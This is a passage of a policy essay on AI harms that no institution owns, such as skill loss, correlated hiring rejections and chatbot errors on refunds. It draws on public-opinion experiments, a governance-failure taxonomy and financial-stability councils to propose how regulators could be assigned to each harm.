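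The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The items about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms.

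In the second experiment, however, participants who read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Häggström also reports a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first read about safety concerns became more supportive of work on ethical problems.

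These experiments measured opinions, and a legislature's timetable is much less elastic than a reader's sympathy. The record there is mixed:

- In October 2023, after months of publicity about extinction, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as security. His successor later revoked it.
- In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.
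- That same month, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit covered subjects related to existential risk.
- In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias.

The last two examples support the complaint better than the experiments do, although the institute's change reflected an interest in crime and national security as well as catastrophe. There is little sign that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms. It is still unclear whether such talk changes what officials work on.

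Hoes and Gilardi also found that misinformation and job losses were among the immediate problems that worried people most, and that these remained priorities even for participants who had just read about extinction. A lack of public concern therefore can't be the main reason that nobody is responsible for the slow, accidental decline of shared knowledge.

### Are the gaps an illusion?

The search for unowned harms may cover the wrong fields. Labour economists study the loss of junior jobs, media scholars study misinformation, and competition authorities have investigated large companies for more than a century. Few of these researchers and regulators publish at FAccT or work at an AI safety laboratory. The 15 labels for job losses may show only that economists publish in economics journals. The main comparison of taxonomies has the same weakness, because it excluded frameworks about a single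 risk.

Smuha gives this objection some support. She writes that many societal risks aren't specific to AI and that treating them as if they were may be counterproductive. An AI agency that took over responsibility for unemployment would have to learn what a labour ministry already knows. It might also miss job losses that AI didn't cause.

The objection is right about expertise, but owning a harm also requires a duty to act and the power to do so. An economist who finds that firms exposed to AI hire fewer graduates can't make any firm hire one, and a media scholar can't order a correction. How much of that duty and power is missing varies from harm to harm.

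| Harm | Who already works on it | What is missing | Is there a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres' use of power and water | Utility regulators, environmental agencies | Little, although they may decide badly | No |
| AI companies' market power | Competition authorities | Speed | Mostly no |
| Fewer junior jobs | Labour economists and ministries | Powers that apply when nobody is dismissed | Partly |
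| AI companies' political influence | Election regulators, procurement offices, political scientists | Anyone who must consider the combined effect | Partly |
| Adults' loss of skills | Researchers in education and human-computer interaction | A duty towards workers who change employers | Yes, outside a few professions |
| Decline of a shared factual record | Communication researchers | A duty to maintain it | Yes, but its size is unknown |
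| Rejection by many employers at once | A few computer scientists | Data on applicants across employers, and a duty towards them | Yes |

The objection removes some apparent gaps and narrows others. It is strongest where an older body can act on a harm regardless of its cause, as environmental agencies do with emissions from power stations.

It does worst where AI has created a connection that older bodies had no reason to watch. Before many firms could buy the same screening model, if all of them wrongly rejected the same applicant, the rejections were less likely to have a common cause.

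Some gaps may also come from laws that nobody has applied to AI yet. Kommerskollegium wants authorities to make better use of the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, with more access to companies' data and better tools for assessing risk, and doesn't propose new legislation. In such a case, the law may already impose a duty that authorities lack the means to carry out, which still leaves the harm without an owner.

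### Harms that may need no owner

Sometimes it is reasonable for a harm to have no owner. Sætra and Danaher list four standard responses to a risk: tolerate it, treat it, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. Tolerating a small harm can be sensible if preventing it would be a greater burden than the harm itself.

In the earlier illustration, errors in search summaries cost the average user five cents over five years, or $20 million a year in total. A regulator with an annual budget of $10 million that prevented a tenth of those losses would spend $8 million more than it saved. If the average loss were one dollar, the same regulator would save users $40 million a year. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so we can't yet tell whether leaving the problem alone is wise.

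Sætra and Danaher treat toleration as a decision that follows an assessment. A government that studies the errors and decides to live with them has made a choice that voters can question. If no one has studied the errors, the harm may continue only because each official assumes it is somebody else's concern. Sætra and Danaher call this danger "organized irresponsibility", a phrase they borrow from the sociologist Ulrich Beck.

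Transferring a risk deserves more suspicion. An employer that replaces trainees with AI saves money but may pass the cost of lost skills on to other firms. Sætra and Danaher note that this is a good option for a company but a poor one for society.

Markets and habits are most likely to correct a harm when the people who suffer it can notice it, avoid it without too much effort or expense, and recover from it. Someone who finds a shop closed because a search summary gave the wrong hours can check the shop's website next time. The market should eventually ease the memory shortage as new factories open.

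Norms can also change for the worse. If everyone expects job applications to be machine-written, an applicant who writes their own gains little from the effort. If every firm cuts its trainees, a firm that still trains people risks losing them to rivals once they are useful.

Those conditions give a rough way to decide which harms can wait. Wrong opening hours meet all of them. But a worker may not notice a fading skill until the software fails, and relearning it could then be slow. An applicant rejected by five employers using the same model can't see the cause or choose a different model, and may have missed the year when graduates usually find their first job.

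## How these harms could be assigned

When people can't notice a harm, avoid it or recover from it, somebody else has to act for them. It is tempting to give each type of harm to the agency whose name fits best, so that job losses go to the labour ministry and misinformation to the communications regulator. But that agency may be unable to interrupt the events that lead to the harm. A more reliable procedure starts with those events:

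1. Write out the chain of events that ends in the harm, and find a link that someone could break.
2. List everyone who could break it, including companies.
3. Check whether each of them has the duty, the power and the means to do so.
4. Name one lead, and supply whatever it lacks.
5. Name a reviewer outside the lead, and set a date for checking whether the harm has shrunk.

Expert ratings of responsibility help only with the list of candidates, because a high score for "governance actors" doesn't single out an agency.

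### Why the type of harm doesn't identify the link

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests how well language models predict the effects of AI policies. It also describes an earlier pilot in which the team hand-coded 57 cases from AI and from older fields such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. The pilot sorts cases by how governance fails.

| Type of failure | Example | What is missing |
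|---|---|---|
| Foreign free-riding: the decisive actor is outside the rule's reach | Shipowners who register under flags of convenience | Coverage |
| Enforcement gap: people can see the problem, but nobody has authority to act | AI reporting rules with no power to order a pause | Enforcement |
| Capability leakage: the holder loses control of a dangerous capability | A.Q. Khan's black market in nuclear technology | Containment |
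| Open-weight proliferation: anyone can copy a model, and nobody can recall it | Meta's Llama model, which spread online in 2023 | Containment |
| Governance lag: the hazard changes faster than institutions respond | The late declaration of an Ebola emergency | Timeliness |
| Rivalry acceleration: rivals can't check one another's restraint | The Anglo-German naval race | Verification |
| Systemic dependency: many users rely on one component | The 2003 blackout in North America | Resilience |

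Le and colleagues matched these failures to the seven domains of the MIT repository and found harm from malicious actors under four of the failures. Suppose criminals use two AI models for the same kind of fraud. One developer is abroad, outside the country's jurisdiction. The other developer reports the fraud to a domestic regulator that has no power to intervene. The victims lose money in the same way, but the first case requires an agreement with another government and the second a new legal power.

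Very different harms can also have the same weak link. In one of the pilot's examples, a government lets infrastructure operators use any AI system whose supplier has satisfactory safety documents. Many operators choose the same supplier, and a single fault then disrupts them all. Backup systems and a wider choice of suppliers would help, but stricter paperwork would not. The hiring model that five employers share creates much the same dependence on one system, although a harm taxonomy would put power cuts and lost job opportunities far apart. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI adoption in US critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks.

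Le and colleagues look for the weakest part of a policy by scoring it on relevance, coverage, verification, enforcement, timeliness and containment, then multiplying the scores. Suppose a rule on reporting incidents scores 0.8 on five of these and 0.1 on enforcement. The product is 0.8<sup>5</sup> × 0.1, or about 0.03. Perfect verification would raise it only to about 0.04, but raising enforcement to 0.5 would raise it to about 0.16. The researchers use these scores to compare possible fixes, not as probabilities.

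Choosing the link still takes judgement. The researchers' labels matched the findings of official inquiries in four of the eight cases they compared. A language model given only neutral facts did better, matching 8 of 11 inquiries. For the Fukushima nuclear disaster, the inquiry emphasised weak enforcement, while the researchers' label was resilience and the model's was verification. Anyone using the procedure should therefore record a second-choice link and switch to it if work on the first doesn't reduce the harm.

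The pilot also classifies failures of governance, but there may be no rule covering an unowned harm, and so no failure to classify. Of 26 reports from the AI Incident Database, 19 fitted none of the seven types. The scheme is probably more useful for testing a proposed remedy than for finding harms that need one.

### The options and their costs

Once the link is clear, a government has several ways to make someone responsible for it.

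| Option | Suits | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Widen an existing regulator's mandate | A link the regulator already has power over | New work displaces old work unless the budget grows |
| Extend companies' systemic-risk assessments | Harms that show up mainly in a company's own data | The company judges itself |
| Create a cross-agency council | Harms that combine or cross sectors | Members can agree on a problem and still leave it alone |
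| Put duties on developers | Faults in a model or product | Developers can't control every use, and fixed costs weigh most on small firms |
| Rely on liability and insurance | Large losses with a clear victim and cause | Small, scattered losses seldom reach a court |
| Monitor the harm, with a trigger for action | Harms of unknown size | Surveys cost money, and somebody must be bound to act on them |

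Adding economic harms to the risks that developers must assess under the EU's Code of Practice would not require a new agency. But a regulator would have to specify the assessment method, or developers could choose one that made the harm look small.

Liability costs the state little, but it leaves some harms uncompensated. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules cover software, including AI. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who missed a refund because of a chatbot's error would have no claim under these rules.

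Insurance has a different problem when many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year. It expects $10 million in claims a year. If the firms' failures are independent, it will very rarely get more than 20 claims in a year. If all the firms depend on one model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but a small insurer could go bankrupt. In 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover.

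Monitoring makes most sense for the decline of a shared factual record, since nobody knows how large that harm is. At $30 an interview, a yearly survey of 20,000 people would cost $600,000, which is little for a national government. Setting a level that triggers a response matters as much as the survey. American states already do this for unemployment, paying extra weeks of benefits when the rate passes a threshold.

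A monitoring body could also track how well a society would cope with AI harms. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes that risk assessments, which now depend heavily on tests of the models, also consider the setting in which people use AI. An AI outage, for example, would do less harm in a country whose programmers can still work without AI.

Legislatures also have to be willing to act. Le and colleagues classified 11 real AI measures by public concern and cost to industry. All three that combined high concern with low cost passed. Five others had expert support but were costly and drew less public concern, and four of those failed. The sample is tiny and the researchers assigned the costs themselves, but the pattern suggests that measures against slow harms may struggle to pass, because such harms seldom alarm voters. It also supports starting with low-cost measures, such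 as monitoring or a small change to an existing mandate.

### What finance has learned

Before the 2008 crisis, financial regulators mostly checked individual firms, and hardly anyone was responsible for monitoring risks that built up between them. In 2010 the United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which brings together the heads of the federal financial regulators under the Treasury Secretary. The EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in the same year.

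FSOC's job is to spot dangers to the financial system, deal with new ones and strengthen market discipline. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* explains that it is not a regulator. It can recommend action to a member agency, or to Congress if no agency has the authority to act. In 15 years, it has used its formal power to recommend reforms to agencies only once, for money market funds in 2012. It has rarely made formal recommendations to Congress, and Congress has acted on none of them.

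The one formal recommendation to agencies seems to have helped. The Securities and Exchange Commission had abandoned its own reform that summer for lack of votes, but it adopted new rules in 2014.

FSOC also has the stronger power to place a financial firm that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision. This requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary. FSOC did this to GE Capital in 2013, then lifted the supervision in 2016 after GE had sold most of that business. The insurer MetLife instead challenged FSOC's decision to supervise it in court and won.

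Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in 2012 that the council's annual reports often left out who should carry out a recommendation, or by when. American Banker describes a later GAO review, which noted that FSOC could not compel action even when its members agreed. GAO's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023) reports that the council had designated firms for extra regulation only from 2012 to 2014, and repeats an earlier finding that its nonbinding recommendations don't match its mission. GAO also found that FSOC had no systematic way to review how well its procedures worked.

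The ESRB, chaired by the president of the European Central Bank, can't compel anyone either. It issues warnings and recommendations, and whoever receives a recommendation must comply or explain why not. In 2016 it warned eight countries about their housing markets. In 2019 it sent recommendations to six of them because the risks remained. A European Commission review in 2014 supported keeping the board but advised it to look further beyond banking.

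Britain gave more power to its equivalent, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which can direct regulators to use certain tools, including limits on mortgage lending.

We can't tell how many crises these bodies have prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Still, their record suggests that a council for AI harms that combine should name an agency and a deadline in each recommendation, require the agency to comply or explain in public, and be able to give binding directions in a few defined cases. An AI council would start with less information, because banks already report their loans and losses in standard forms, while employers don't report which screening models they use.

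### Preparing for harm that gets through

No owner will prevent every harm, so some of the work is limiting damage afterwards. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped develop the agenda in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The 2025 edition had three main areas: assessing risks, building safe systems and controlling them after release. The new edition adds societal resilience because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

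Resilience here means the ability to identify, resist, absorb and recover from harm, and to adapt afterwards. The proposals include:

- tracking how people use AI, who uses large amounts of computing power, and where models and AI-generated content come from;
- sharing reports of incidents between companies and countries, much as rival aircraft makers pool accident data;
- teaching the public to recognise scams, propaganda and fake content;
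- giving AI agents identities and reputations, and adapting markets to their presence.

Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that people can evade most of the monitoring methods, and that researchers struggle to study AI's diffuse effects on education, work and equality. They also say institutions may not adapt fast enough. The agenda spreads the work among companies, governments and others, which is reasonable for a research document, but each proposal would still need someone responsible for it. For example, the EU weakened employers' duty to train their staff in the same month that the Consensus called for better AI literacy.

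In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on aligning models or keeping them from people who would misuse them. Their new research organisation, STABL, plans to measure particular benefits and harms and to propose ways of making society more resilient.

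They also think institutions provide stability but need serious reform. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They would look for ways to make testing faster, and criticise people who treat existing procedures as fixed. The same reasoning applies to institutions that used effort as a filter. A conference can't make papers hard to write again, so its organisers need another way to choose among them.

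### A harm that fits an existing regulator

In the earlier example, a chatbot's wrong answers about fees, refunds and deadlines cost 20 million Americans $100 each. For instance, the chatbot gives a user the wrong deadline, the user trusts it and misses the real one, and the shop keeps the money.

Users would have to check every answer, because they don't know which ones are wrong. Shops could accept late returns, but they didn't cause the mistake. The developer can reach all 20 million people with one change, by showing the shop's own page whenever someone asks about a refund. If that led 40% of them to find the right deadline in time, it would save $800 million.

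The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the natural lead:

- **Duty.** It already has to prevent unfair and deceptive business practices.
- **Power.** It can order a company to change a practice, and a company that breaks the order risks a penalty of over $50,000 per violation. It can also demand information before it suspects anyone of breaking the law, as it did with seven companies in a 2025 inquiry into AI companions.
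- **Means.** It has lawyers and economists but would need people to test chatbots.

The FTC would still have to prove that the practice was unfair. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also made it harder for the agency to recover victims' money, which is a good reason to focus on prevention.

Congress could fill most of the gap by directing the FTC to measure the errors and funding the tests. Each quarter, testers might ask every major chatbot 1,000 questions with known answers. If more than 3% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, the FTC would have to act or publish its reasons for not acting. At that error rate, a sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so a result of 3.2% would justify a second test before an investigation. The questions would have to change each time so that developers couldn't prepare for them. The GAO, which audits federal agencies, could review the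 results after two years.

If the tests showed that most errors came from out-of-date shop websites, the intervention should target the shops instead. The FTC has authority over most of them too.

### A harm that fits none

The hiring example is harder to assign. Five employers buy the same screening model, it misclassifies the same 2,000 qualified applicants, and each employer rejects them automatically.

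One link is the shared model. Employers could buy different models, but those may have a common weakness, as the earlier calculation showed. Automatic rejection is easier to change. Suppose a person at each employer rereads a random 10% of rejected applications and recognises a qualified applicant 80% of the time. A wrongly rejected applicant then has an 8% chance of having the rejection reversed at each employer. The chance that all five still reject them is 0.92<sup>5</sup>, or 66%, so the number rejected everywhere falls from 2,000 to about 1,320. If each employer rereads 30%, the number falls to about 510.

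This doesn't require following an applicant from one employer to the next, but it would take staff time, much of it spent on applicants who really were unqualified.

In an EU country, several bodies could require or carry out such checks.

| Candidate | Duty | Power | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Covers its own decisions | Can change its own screening | Sees only its own applicants |
| Vendor | Must manage its system's risks once the AI Act's hiring rules start in December 2027 | Can change the model for every customer | Contracts and privacy law may stop it from linking applicants' records |
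| Equality body | Covers discrimination | Can often investigate or support a complaint | Has no data across employers |
| Labour ministry | Helps people find work | Has little power over software | May know who remains unemployed, but not why |
| National authority for the AI Act | Enforces the Act | Can demand documents and order corrections | Has technical staff, but no data on repeated rejection |

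None of them has all three. The AI Act authority comes closest, because the Act lets it demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the rules but still endangers fundamental rights or other public interests. But the authority has no explicit duty to look for repeated rejection, and it lacks the data to find it.

A government could add the duty and have the authority collect the data using invented applicants. The authority would write 5,000 CVs showing suitable qualifications, run them through the main vendors' models, and count the CVs that every model rejects. If five models each reject 20% independently, all five should reject one or two of the CVs. If they share the weakness described earlier, they should all reject about 59. That difference would be obvious, even though the correlation between any two models is small. Using invented applicants also avoids the privacy problem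 of combining real people's records.

The authority would lead, and could require vendors to correct shared weaknesses and employers to reread some rejected applications. The labour ministry could list the kinds of CV its jobseekers have, and the national audit office could check after three years whether fewer qualified CVs failed everywhere. Recruiters would have to agree on who counts as qualified, and employers often adjust a vendor's settings, so the test would only approximate real hiring.

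### Objections

A mandate such as "protect the shared factual record" is too vague to enforce, and a regulator could claim success whatever happened. The duty should instead specify a link to break and a measurement, as with the 3% threshold for chatbots. GAO's *Macroprudential Oversight* (2021) sets out principles for judging financial oversight that start with a body's mandate and end with evaluation. The same approach would suit AI harms. If nobody can specify a link to break, the government should fund monitoring and wait before creating new powers.

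Critics also fear that an official who decides which lawful answers are accurate could become a censor, and that a cautious regulator might block products that do more good than harm. Kapoor and colleagues point to resistance to self-driving cars despite evidence that they are safer than human drivers. Choosing a narrow link reduces these risks. A regulator can require a chatbot to show a shop's refund page without judging political speech, and can test for repeated rejection without dictating whom an employer hires. A new power can also expire after five years unless the legislature renews it, and the lead should have to count a product's benefits as well as its errors.

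Making more agencies responsible for these harms could duplicate work, since a company might have to explain the same incident to a consumer regulator, a privacy authority and an AI office. Finance has had this problem too. According to American Banker, GAO found that the Federal Reserve and the government's financial research office were missing opportunities to share their monitoring. A single lead agency and a common reporting form would help, but some overlap is worth keeping because one agency may notice what another has missed.

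Capture by industry is harder to prevent. Much of the expertise in AI belongs to people who work for developers, have worked for them or hope to. The inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident blamed a regulator that had grown too close to the companies it supervised. An outside reviewer makes capture more difficult, but companies can court reviewers too. Publishing each round of test questions and answers after use would let journalists and academics repeat the work. Writing the trigger for action into law would also help, because companies that wanted a higher threshold would have to lobby the legislature in public.
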